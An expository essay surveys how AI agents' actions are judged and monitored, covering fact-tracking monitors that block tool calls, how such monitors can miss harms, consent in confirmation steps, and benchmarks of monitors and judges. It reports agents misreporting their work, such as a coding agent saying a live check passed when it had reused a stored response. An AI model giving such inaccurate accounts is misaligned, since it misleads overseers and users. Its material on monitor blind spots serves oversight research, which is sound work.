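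Outcomes are still useful in retraining because they are evidence about the sources an agent relies on. The effect in Nakayashiki's experiment was much larger when the log contained no statement that failures were independent, and in those cases a recent failure could be reasonable evidence that the tool had broken. One overpayment might be bad luck, but twenty from the same outdated price table would show that the table is unreliable, and an agent that knew about them could no longer justify relying on it.

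To stop an action in time, a monitor has to rely on evidence because, like the agent, it can't see the facts directly. But it should use all the evidence it has, including evidence the agent lacks. Stopping the agent does not imply that the agent was at fault.

### How a fact becomes established

During a run, a judge can treat a fact as established if an observation of it meets these conditions:

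- It comes from a source that the shop trusts for that kind of fact.
- It is recent enough. If the observation dates from time $s$ and the action takes place at time $t$, then $t - s \leq L$, where $L$ is the longest the shop is willing to rely on that kind of fact without checking again.
- Nothing later contradicts it.

Which source to trust depends on the fact in question. A customer is the best source on which item they want to return, but not on whether a manager has approved the refund. An agent's own statements don't count as another source. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a product with "clicky switches". An earlier response from a trusted source has to show that the product has them, and a mention by the agent isn't enough.

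The limit $L$ also varies. A delivery address might stay reliable for weeks, but a stock level might be out of date within a minute. In another of Barke and Murali's examples, an agent checks a user's calendar early in a conversation and schedules a meeting much later. They recommend that the agent check the calendar again before creating the event.

The third condition is harder to apply than it looks, because it concerns something absent. The Philosophers' Magazine discusses a similar problem about promises. Knowing that a person made a promise isn't enough to work out what she ought to do, because it also matters whether she made it freely and whether she has a more urgent duty. Likewise, a customer's payment of $102 justifies a refund only if there has been no earlier refund, no fraud, and so on. An agent can't check everything that might matter, so the shop has to decide which facts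 the agent must check and which it may assume.

To apply any of these conditions, a monitor needs the provenance of each fact, a record of where it came from and when. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that a safeguard that looks only at the current tool call can miss that an outdated memory influenced that call. With provenance, the system could find that memory and stop relying on it.

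### A monitor that keeps track of facts

Barke and Murali propose a monitor that updates a compact record of the run after each step. The record holds the facts established so far, where they came from, the constraints in force, and the obligations the agent has yet to meet. Before each tool call, the monitor checks whether this record supports the call.

One of their examples is a call to `exchange_delivered_order_items`. The call can have all the required arguments and still be unjustified, because the agent must first establish that the item was delivered, that the replacement meets the customer's requirements and that the customer has confirmed the exchange. Suppose a customer wants to swap a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The monitor's record would develop like this:

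| Event | New entry in the record | Would the monitor allow the exchange now? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for the swap | Constraint: clicky switches. Obligation: get confirmation | No |
| `get_order_details` returns the order | The order contains the keyboard and its status is "delivered" | No, there is no suitable replacement yet |
| A product lookup returns a keyboard | It is in stock and has clicky switches | No, the customer has not confirmed |
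| The customer confirms | The obligation is met | Yes |

If the agent calls the tool after the third event, the monitor blocks the call and the agent can still ask the customer. In Barke and Murali's other main example, an agent tries to refund $127 for an order whose return status is "not shipped". The monitor blocks the refund, and the agent requests confirmation of the return instead. A monitor can't block an email or an order that has already gone out, so Barke and Murali recommend aborting, restarting or passing the case to a person.

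The monitor can also check rules that no single call reveals, such as a budget that several individually acceptable purchases exceed.

The design seems sensible, but the essay doesn't test it, and Barke and Murali point out some difficulties. One is that different records of the same run can lead to different verdicts. Suppose an agent must not acquire a resource twice without releasing it in between, and it hands the resource to a sub-agent. The verdict can then depend on whether the log places the release before or after the sub-agent's work. A monitor can also miss harm that its designers didn't think of. One that tracks only the reading and sending of emails won't catch the agent leaking a password in between, unless it blocks every action not on a permitted list.

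This kind of monitor enforces the evidence standard, so it will approve the wrong refund if the shop trusts its order records and the $120 figure is recent enough.

### Comparing what an agent treats as settled with its evidence

A judge can make a similar comparison after a run. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) first split the user's goal into requirements that can be checked separately. At each step, a language model infers from the agent's next action whether the agent treats a requirement as settled. It also looks for evidence on that requirement, both internal (the agent's own reflections and tool inputs) and external (tool outputs and other feedback). The model must point to the part of the trace that supports each claim. A program discards claims with unsuitable pointers and then assigns one of eight labels.

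| Agent treats it as settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

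The agent's behaviour matches the evidence in the first four rows but not in the last four. If an agent exchanges the keyboard with no sign in the trace that the keyboard was delivered, the label for that requirement is "ungrounded". But if the agent had written "the keyboard has arrived" in its notes, the label could be "self grounded", which counts as a match. That label helps explain the agent's behaviour, but a monitor that has to approve the exchange should require external evidence.

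Vineis and colleagues applied the method to 548 traces of agents that answered questions. For 32 of these, a human annotator wrote a reference report directly from the trace. On average, the method's reports got 81.6% of the reference entries right, compared with 6.1% when the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, filled in the whole report in one go. A single wrong label or piece of supporting evidence made an entry wrong, and this strict scoring probably accounts for some of the gap. The method's score fell to 64.4% on the traces from TRAIL, which contain mostly the agent's reasoning and no explicit external tool calls.

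The method doesn't assess whether the agent's answer is correct, as Vineis and colleagues stress.

### Reading the facts and acting on them

An agent may not act on the right facts even when they are in the trace and it has read them correctly. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied this mainly in "System One" models, which pick an agent's next action from a list without writing any reasoning. They gave each model a state from an agent's run and asked it to choose the next action. Separately, they asked it factual questions about the same state, such as whether the last action had succeeded.

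In the simulated environments, the correct actions were defined using only information available to the agent. If an agent needed an object it had not yet seen, the correct action was to search somewhere new, even though the simulator held the object's exact location. A judge using that location would have expected the agent to walk straight to the object.

Li and colleagues tested 17 fast systems and one reasoning model, GPT-6.1, on 19,663 states. For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions came in states where the system had answered every factual question correctly. When these systems got at least one fact wrong, they still chose a correct action 62–70% of the time, so a correct action is weak evidence that the agent understood the situation.

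The questions might have missed a fact that mattered. To rule this out, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 states in which four facts and an ordered list of rules fully determined the right action. JEV, a commercial System One model, answered almost all the factual questions correctly but chose the right action only 79% of the time. When it received the facts without the trace, it chose correctly every time. A program that applied the rules to JEV's own answers chose correctly 99.6% of the time. This supports Barke and Murali's idea of having a program check actions against recorded facts, at least where the rules are explicit.

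In another test, Li and colleagues edited one field of a customer-service record so that the policy required a different tool call. Four strong systems answered all the factual questions about the edited records correctly, but changed the call in only 22–57% of 83 cases. So a judge shouldn't assume an agent used a fact just because it appears in the trace, or even because the agent can state it.

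Some of the actions marked wrong were defensible. In the simulated environments, 5–42% of them were also optimal, depending on the system and the environment. On the τ²-bench states where the expected action was a tool call, 80% of GPT-6.1's errors were replies to the customer or repeated lookups. The expected actions came from successful runs, so extra caution counted as a mistake. Whether it was actually a mistake depends on how likely the record was to be wrong and how much damage a wrong call could do.

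### When sources disagree

The order record might show $120 while the payment provider shows $102. The newer entry isn't necessarily right, so the shop could rank its sources for each kind of fact, presumably putting the payment provider first for amounts paid. Without a ranking, neither amount is established, and the agent should ask before it refunds anything.

A judge can also defer to a false opinion despite having direct evidence against it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) illustrates this with a single case, in which two judges inspected the same database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved. One of them had also received a false assessment from a supposed expert. It deferred to the expert and failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other judge gave it 0.99.

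### When facts change before the action

A fact can also be true when the agent checks it and false when the agent acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to agents, which normally assume that nothing changes between one step and the next. For example, the shop's agent might check that nobody has refunded order 4417, and a colleague might then refund it just before the agent does.

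*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, defines such "stale" actions formally. Let $v(a, s)$ be 1 if action $a$ is valid on screen $s$ and 0 if it isn't. An action is stale if

$$v(a, s_{\text{seen}}) > v(a, s_{\text{acted on}})$$

A stale action is one that was valid on the screen the agent saw but not on the screen it acted on. Such an action is wrong given the facts, but correct given what the agent had seen, unless the agent should have looked again.

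One defence is to give each record a version number and block the action if the number has changed. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that this also blocks harmless actions. In their example, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. A routine audit update and a failed validation both change the version number, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. A better check is to test the facts that matter for the action at the moment of the write. In the shop, a version check would stop the refund even if a colleague had only added a note to the order. The better check would stop it only if something relevant had changed, such as the refunded total.

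The check has to be part of the write. If the agent looks up the refunded total and then issues the refund as a separate step, a colleague can still issue a refund in between, however short the gap. If the database checks the total and records the refund in a single transaction, the second refund fails no matter when the agent last looked up the total.

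## Why does the user's own understanding matter?

An action can fit the instructions, the state and the facts and still be wrong, because the user expected something else. Suppose order 4417 contains a lamp, a kettle and a toaster. The customer wants to cancel only the lamp and thinks each item has its own order number, so they just write "please cancel 4417". The agent checks that the order hasn't shipped, cancels it and refunds the $120 the customer paid. The order number matches the message, the preconditions held and the refund is the right amount, but the customer still wanted the kettle and the toaster.

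To find this kind of error, a judge has to distinguish what the user wants, what the user believes the agent will do, and what the user believes the agent has done. Here, the customer wants to keep two items, expects the agent to cancel only the lamp, and, after reading "done", believes the other two are on their way.

These can also differ in other ways. A customer might cancel the lamp to buy it again at a sale price, not knowing that the sale is over. The agent then does what the customer expected, but the customer doesn't get the cheaper lamp. Or the agent may do the right thing but report it badly, so that the customer thinks the kettle is gone and buys another. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a participant was ordering food through an agent. The agent's log listed three items as added to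 the cart, and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two.

### Common ground

The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people in a conversation come to share beliefs like these. Their common ground is the knowledge and assumptions they share and take each other to share. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) argue that the speaker and the listener have to establish that the listener has understood what was said, because uttering the right sentence at the right time isn't enough.

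Understanding is never perfect, so people need a standard for when to stop checking. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call this the grounding criterion, which is met when both sides believe that the listener has understood to a degree "sufficient for current purposes". The criterion therefore rises with the stakes. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example of a man who hates being stood up in public, so he needs stronger evidence that the other person has understood the arrangement. Similarly, the shop's agent can look up an order without checking with the customer, but it should check before an irreversible cancellation.

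*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of "common ground" to AI agents. It uses the term only for whether the user and the agent are working from matching assumptions, and doesn't suggest that agents understand things as people do. Users need to know what the agent is about to do, whether it achieved the goal and whether there were side effects. The agent may misunderstand or ignore a stated goal, so users also need a way to check what it took the goal to be.

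Older research deals with how to restore shared beliefs after a mistake. Garland, Lesh and Rich (2003), in *Responding to and Recovering from Mistakes during Collaboration*, built a program that works through a task with a user and keeps track of their shared plan. The mistakes it handles are the user's:

1. The user does something that the plan can't explain.
2. The program relaxes the plan's constraints, such as the order of the steps, to see if the action is a near miss. If the user presses a button too early, for example, the action would have been right later on.
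3. If the mistake interferes with the current goal, the program adds an explicit recovery step to the plan.
4. It tells the user about the mistake and the recovery, so that both know which actions are repairs and which belong to the original task.

The last two steps are just as useful when the agent makes the mistake. When the shop's agent restores an order it cancelled by mistake, it should also tell the customer, who may have seen the cancellation email and started shopping elsewhere.

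Garland and colleagues also warn that an apparent mistake can be intentional. A user might open a window to check share prices, and an assistant trying to help might close it because it covers the user's current task. The researchers consider it difficult and risky to guess what misconception led to a wrong action, which is a good reason for an agent to ask the user.

### What does a "yes" authorise?

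Agents usually establish common ground before a risky action through a confirmation step, in which the agent describes what it is about to do and the user approves. Medical ethics has a well-developed theory of such approvals. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* treats consent as an authorisation of a specific action, which waives a person's normal protections only in limited ways. *“The angel of the house” in the realm of ART* summarises the ethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's conditions for an autonomous choice: the person must act intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences. A customer who clicks "yes" without knowing what order 4417 contains acts intentionally and without controlling influences, but does not understand what they are approving.

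Consent also depends on common ground. *Consent in organ transplantation* cites the concern that informed consent may lose its impact when the parties interpret the decision differently, for instance because they understand an illness differently. The customer and the shop have a smaller version of this problem because they disagree about what an order number refers to.

A judge assessing a confirmation step has to compare what the agent showed the user, what the user understood and approved, and what the agent then did.

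| Summary shown | What the customer thinks it means | What the agent does | Does the "yes" cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel 4417?" | Cancel the lamp | Cancels all three items | No |
| "Cancel the lamp and refund $40?" | Cancel the lamp | Cancels all three items | No |
| "Cancel the lamp, kettle and toaster and refund $120?" | Cancel all three | Cancels all three and refunds $120 | Yes |
| The same | Cancel all three | Cancels all three and gives $120 in store credit | Not the store credit |
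| The same | Cancel the lamp (the customer didn't read the list) | Cancels all three and refunds $120 | Disputed |

A program can catch the errors in the second and fourth rows by comparing the summary with the tool calls, if the shop kept the summary. It can't catch the error in the first row, because cancelling all three items matches the summary.

A "yes" is good evidence only if a customer who wanted something else would probably have refused. By Bayes' rule,

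$$\frac{P(\text{all}\mid\text{yes})}{P(\text{lamp}\mid\text{yes})} = \frac{P(\text{all})}{P(\text{lamp})} \times \frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{all})}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{lamp})}$$

where "all" means that the customer wants to cancel everything and "lamp" that they want to cancel only the lamp. Suppose 80% of customers who send such a message want to cancel everything. Asked "Cancel 4417?", 98% of them agree, but so do 90% of those who want to cancel only the lamp, because they think that is what the question means. A "yes" then raises the probability that the customer wants everything cancelled from 80% to just 81%. If the summary lists the three items, perhaps only 10% of the lamp customers agree, mostly by not reading it. A "yes" then raises the probability to about 98%. The numbers are invented, but the vague question does badly for any numbers where both groups are likely to agree.

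People also seem to judge consent as more valid when the information behind it is more specific. In an experiment in *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* (2026), participants rated the validity of a woman's consent to donate eggs for research on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.49 if she had received specific information, 5.79 if the information was broad, and 4.87 if there was none. Participants still tended to accept consent based on broad information. Cancelling a kettle order is much less sensitive than donating eggs, so customers may be more relaxed about it.

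The last row of the table is disputed because ethicists disagree about how much understanding consent requires. *Contentment is not consent* (2026) presents the philosopher Tom Dougherty's view that consent is valid only if the person has understood the relevant information, including the alternatives. *Advance research directives* describes a rival view that consent is a communicative act between people, and its validity doesn't depend on how much the person understood. The rival view seems more workable for the shop if the summary was short and clear, since no shop can test every customer's comprehension. But it would be a bad rule for vague summaries, because the shop would benefit from the vagueness.

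A user needs less understanding to refuse an action than to consent to it. According to *Contentment is not consent*, an objection counts even if the person couldn't have given valid consent. So if a customer misreads the summary and answers "no", the agent should still stop.

### Which decisions should the user see?

An agent can't ask the user about every choice, so someone has to work out which ones the user would want to check. Sun, Yan and colleagues released the AgentMonBench benchmark in October 2026 (*What Did the Agent Actually Do?*) to test how well language models can do this for software projects. It has three parts with 100 examples each.

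The first part, SpecGAP, tests whether a monitor can find choices that the requirements leave open. Sun and colleagues started with complete task documents and matching code, and deleted 484 important conditions, four or five from most documents. One was a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which could reverse a ranking of models. They checked that the remaining text was coherent and didn't reveal the deleted conditions, and located the code that implemented each one. The monitor receives the shortened document and the code, and has to find behaviour that the document doesn't specify.

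In SilentSwap, the document stays complete but the code departs from it in five places. For example, a score that should require an exact match might accept any answer with a similar meaning. The project's existing tests still pass after each change. The researchers wrote a separate test for each change to confirm that it was real. Each test passes without its change and fails with it, whether or not the other four are present.

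FeedbackTrace is the part most relevant to users' understanding, because its targets come from what real users later wrote. Sun and colleagues searched recorded sessions with coding agents for messages in which the user pushed back, for instance by correcting the agent or rejecting its approach. They traced each message to the earlier decision that prompted it and ended the record just before the message. From that record, the monitor has to identify the decision, its effect and what the user should confirm. In one example, an agent's cleanup code would delete saved data that the user needed to keep. Pairs of human reviewers agreed on 92–94% of the annotations in each part.

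The researchers also tested a way to organise the evidence, called an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For a session, a program groups the record into units, each containing a user's demand, the agent's actions and its response, and arranges the units by task. For code, each unit is a condition, an operation and a result. Each unit links back to its source. Building the graph doesn't require a language model, but a model reads the graph and decides what to report.

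The table shows scores from 0 to 1, first without the graph and then with it. The first and third columns of scores are averages from two language-model judges.

| Monitor | SpecGAP: missing conditions identified | SilentSwap: changed code located | FeedbackTrace: decision identified | FeedbackTrace: evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 / 0.326 | 0.403 / 0.455 | 0.460 / 0.485 | 0.530 / 0.570 |
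| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 / 0.392 | 0.417 / 0.623 | 0.513 / 0.508 | 0.540 / 0.580 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 / 0.505 | 0.464 / 0.671 | 0.480 / 0.493 | 0.550 / 0.610 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 / 0.331 | 0.294 / 0.425 | 0.378 / 0.480 | 0.480 / 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 / 0.372 | 0.262 / 0.492 | 0.415 / 0.480 | 0.540 / 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 / 0.218 | 0.288 / 0.408 | 0.258 / 0.280 | 0.340 / 0.370 |
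| Kimi K3 | 0.494 / 0.558 | 0.555 / 0.681 | 0.420 / 0.505 | 0.550 / 0.610 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 / 0.526 | 0.560 / 0.708 | 0.443 / 0.518 | 0.510 / 0.570 |

The graph helped models find evidence more than it helped them understand it. On SilentSwap, it raised every model's score for locating the changed code by 0.05 to 0.23, but scores for explaining how the behaviour had changed rose by at most 0.045. On FeedbackTrace, the best score for identifying the decision was 0.513 without the graph and 0.518 with it. All eight models ran with reasoning switched off or set to low, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

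The monitors in the table could assume that every FeedbackTrace example contained a decision worth raising. A monitor in real use has no such guarantee, so Sun and colleagues also tested three models on 50 sessions with such a decision and 50 without. GPT-5.6 Luna, working from the raw record, flagged nearly all of them, 90% of the sessions with such a decision and 88% of those without. GLM-5.3 with the graph had the lowest false-alarm rate, 16%, but caught only 54% of the decisions.

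An examination of three models' failures on FeedbackTrace found that the relevant evidence was always in the monitor's input, so a longer record wouldn't have helped. This is partly because the benchmark excludes sessions where the problem depended on information that appeared only in the later feedback. The case of the customer who thinks 4417 is just the lamp would be excluded for this reason. The benchmark also can't cover decisions that users would have rejected but never noticed.

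Users sometimes revise a requirement after seeing the agent's work, so a pushback doesn't necessarily mean that the agent made a mistake. FeedbackTrace treats the disputed decision as one to raise with the user, which fits these cases better than calling it "wrong".

Sun and colleagues also added the graph to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, along with prompts for the agent to review its work. They ran five research tasks, each once with the additions and once without. In one task, the agent had to choose the best setting for a classifier. One setting had an accuracy of 0.70 and found every positive case, while the other had an accuracy of 0.80 but found only a third of them. Without the additions, Codex chose the more accurate setting and explained its assumption afterwards. With the additions, it asked which measure mattered more, and the user chose accuracy. That answer favours the setting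 Codex had picked on its own, but a user who approves a goal hasn't necessarily approved every choice the agent makes in pursuing it.

In another task, Codex reported that a check of a live online service had passed, when the check had only reused a stored response. With the additions, it told the user that the live connection remained unverified. The connection was untested in both runs, but the user knew this only in the second.

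### How well do users check an agent's work?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, with twelve participants each, of how people review the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The agent's most common mistake, made six times, was to estimate the youth price when it couldn't find it. Only three of the participants affected noticed.

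The right answer wasn't always clear. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed this wanted different calculations, such as the average or the highest price. Other participants changed their criteria as they worked. Some added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, and some asked for a different format after seeing the output. One noticed that the agent had returned five of six recipes and decided that five was probably good enough.

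The agent also made assumptions that most participants never saw. It assumed they were not Washington residents when it looked up aquarium prices, but assumed they were when it looked up prices for a children's museum in the same city. In each case, it took the easier path through the website.

In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to decide whether finished answers were correct. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the summaries. People who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

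For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and compared this interface with the original. Hedges' $g$ is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| | Original interface | New interface | Hedges' $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
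| Confidence, all answers (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

Participants found errors faster, but the difference in accuracy was too small to be meaningful, and they became more confident in their mistakes. The interface's green check marks may be one cause. The researchers prepared the lists by hand and copied the agent's claims, so a requirement got a check mark even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

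The estimates are rough because there were only twelve participants, all employees of one large technology company. The 95% confidence interval for the time saving runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no saving. The interval for confidence in wrong answers runs from 0.01 to 1.88. Still, a judge shouldn't treat a user's confident approval as proof that the agent succeeded.

### Does the user's view settle the matter?

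Some people would say that an action is correct if the user knows what happened and accepts it, because the agent works for the user and the user knows best what they wanted. FeedbackTrace fits this view fairly well, since it starts from users' objections when deciding what a monitor should have raised. A practical argument for the view is that if the shop could overrule the customer's account of what "cancel 4417" meant, it would have little reason to write clear summaries.

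The opposing argument is that users are unreliable and have limited authority. A customer who regrets a cancellation may sincerely but wrongly remember asking to cancel only the lamp. Users also change their minds, and a preference formed after an action can't make that action wrong. And some users want things they have no right to, such as a refund larger than the price.

Users may also lack the knowledge to judge the work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe an agent that had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly was typical and the final numbers were close enough to pass. A user who saw only the result would have approved it,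 but a biologist who reviewed the steps called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

The two sides partly answer different questions. The user is the best authority on what they want and what they expected, but not on what is in the database, what the shop's policy allows or whether an analysis is sound. Even the user's later account of what they expected is only evidence, and the judge should weigh it against their original message and the summary they saw. If the user's criteria changed, the judge should assess each action against the criteria the agent knew about, or should have asked about, when it acted, and use the new criteria to decide what needs fixing.

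Passi and Singh give another reason not to rely on user approval alone. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it. Passi and Singh argue that users can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can do, can observe what it is doing and have real control over it. Users who don't understand what the agent is doing can't tell when to interrupt it.

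The amount of material alone can make observation impractical. In one example Passi and Singh cite, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Passi and Singh also expect more reliable agents to be harder to oversee, because users become complacent. They don't test this, and their fieldwork comes from one biology laboratory, but the overconfidence in the third user study is consistent with their expectation.

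Users who approve actions under these conditions risk becoming what Passi and Singh, borrowing a term from Madeleine Elish, call "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others caused. Passi and Singh want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for oversight. On this view, a customer who answered "yes" to "Cancel 4417?" would not be at fault for losing the kettle, because the shop's system had a record of all three items in the order and could have listed them.

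## How much does a reference improve a judge's verdict?

Reference information takes work to collect, so a shop needs to know how much better a judge's verdicts become with it. This depends a lot on the form in which the judge receives it. The common forms are:

- An expected answer, such as "the customer should get back $102".
- An expected end state, such as a copy of the database in which order 4471 is cancelled and has exactly one refund.
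- A model path, which is a sequence of tool calls that completes the task.
- Rules over the trace, such as "check the customer's identity before any refund".
- A written rubric, which lists criteria and often assigns points to each.

A program can usually apply the first four, but a person or a language model usually has to interpret a rubric. *Mind2Web 2*, a benchmark of 130 web research tasks, arranges each task's criteria in a tree and builds a separate judge from each tree.

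### Comparing a run with a model path

LangSmith is a platform for testing agents. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* describes four ways to compare a run with a model path:

- `strict` requires the same tool calls and messages in the same order, although the wording of the messages can differ.
- `unordered` requires the same tool calls in any order.
- `subset` allows no tool calls beyond those in the model path.
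- `superset` requires all the tool calls in the model path and allows others.

Suppose the shop's model path for a cancellation is to check the customer's identity, look up the order, cancel it and issue the refund. The table applies the four modes to runs that depart from this path.

| What the agent does differently | Correct? | `strict` | `unordered` | `subset` | `superset` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
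| Looks up the order before checking identity | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Also reads the refund policy | Yes | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Uses one tool that cancels and refunds together | Yes | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Also signs the customer up for the newsletter | No | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Never issues the refund | No | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

None of the modes gets every row right. The `strict` mode catches both errors but rejects all three correct runs. The `superset` mode accepts the newsletter, and `subset` would accept an agent that did nothing.

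The arguments cause further mismatches. By default, two calls match only if their arguments are the same, so a refund with the reason "changed their mind" doesn't match one with the reason "customer request". Developers can loosen this rule for individual tools.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a required path, a rule that the agent must follow the standard sequence of tools, in a simulated refund desk. A script produced correct runs, and a program made faulty copies by changing one step in each. The rule caught all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy, and it raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs from the same script. But it flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that broke none of the desk's eight other rules. Some of those 27 may have skipped a step that the eight rules don't cover, but others may only have taken the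 steps in a different order.

If only one part of the order of steps matters, it is better to write a rule for that part, such as "check identity before cancelling", and leave the rest of the path open.

### Judging with and without an expected answer

The clearest evidence on expected answers comes from judges of text. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with full answers, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions after correcting their reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions. Human annotators marked each answer as correct or incorrect, with three annotations per answer, and the researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict.

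Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, and with one written by a human expert. Because each judge had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how well three of the judges agreed with the annotators when grading one answer at a time, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means chance agreement).

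| Judge | Questions it got right: none / own / human reference | Questions it got wrong: none / own / human reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 / 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.16 / 0.13 / 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.23 / 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 / 0.37 / 0.54 | 0.08 / 0.21 / 0.56 |

Without a human reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. Having the judges write their own answers first hardly helped, because those answers were usually wrong. With a human reference, even the small Qwen model gave better verdicts than GPT-4o did without one.

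A model can write the reference, as long as someone has checked it. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average kappa across the five judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answer and 0.69 with the human answer. A shop could have a model propose a refund for each test case and ask a manager to check it, which takes less time than working it out from scratch.

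A judge can also receive the source material instead of a reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that they didn't contain enough information to determine it. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

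Kumar and colleagues then compared giving the judge source material with giving it a reference answer on two tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors the judge flags and the share of correct items it does not flag, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| What Gemini 2.5 Flash saw besides the text it judged | News summaries | Questions with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
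| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

The reference helped a lot where only one answer was right, although part of that advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference. It did harm with the summaries, where adding a good human-written summary to the source raised the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues think this happened because two good summaries can include different facts, so the judge treated a true sentence as unsupported if the reference left it out. A model path fails as a reference for much the same reason. An expected answer works well for judging the amount of a refund, but the facts of the case are probably more useful for judging an apology to a customer.

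The judge doesn't need all the source material. In another of their tests, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. To check a refund, a judge might need only the order's row, its payment history and the relevant paragraph of the policy.

The instructions that come with a reference also matter. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that earlier prompts, which gave the judge a reference but little guidance on how to use it, brought modest gains. Telling the judge to prefer the output closer to the reference worked better. When an agent can do a task in several valid ways, though, this instruction would favour runs that resemble the reference.

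### Judging whole runs, and scoring process and outcome separately

AgentRewardBench, released in 2025, tests judges on complete runs by web agents. Experts reviewed 1,302 runs from five benchmarks and recorded whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that no language-model judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge called successful were failures by the experts' labels. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks tended instead to count too few successes.

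Errors of this size can change which agent looks best. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 931 runs by phone agents and finds that misjudging even 10–15% of runs can shift the agents' rankings substantially.

Rosset and colleagues built a more reliable judge, the Universal Verifier, for agents that use websites. It works roughly as follows:

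1. A language model writes a rubric from the task alone. It doesn't see the run yet, because otherwise it tends to write criteria that fit what the agent did.
2. The model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and selects the best ones for that criterion.
3. It scores the criteria from the actions alone, then again with the screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims.
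4. It looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the cart.
5. It gives a separate verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{maximum}_i}$$

Here $A$ is the set of criteria that apply. For example, a user might ask for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. If the shop has organic blueberries, the criterion for ordinary ones is not in $A$.

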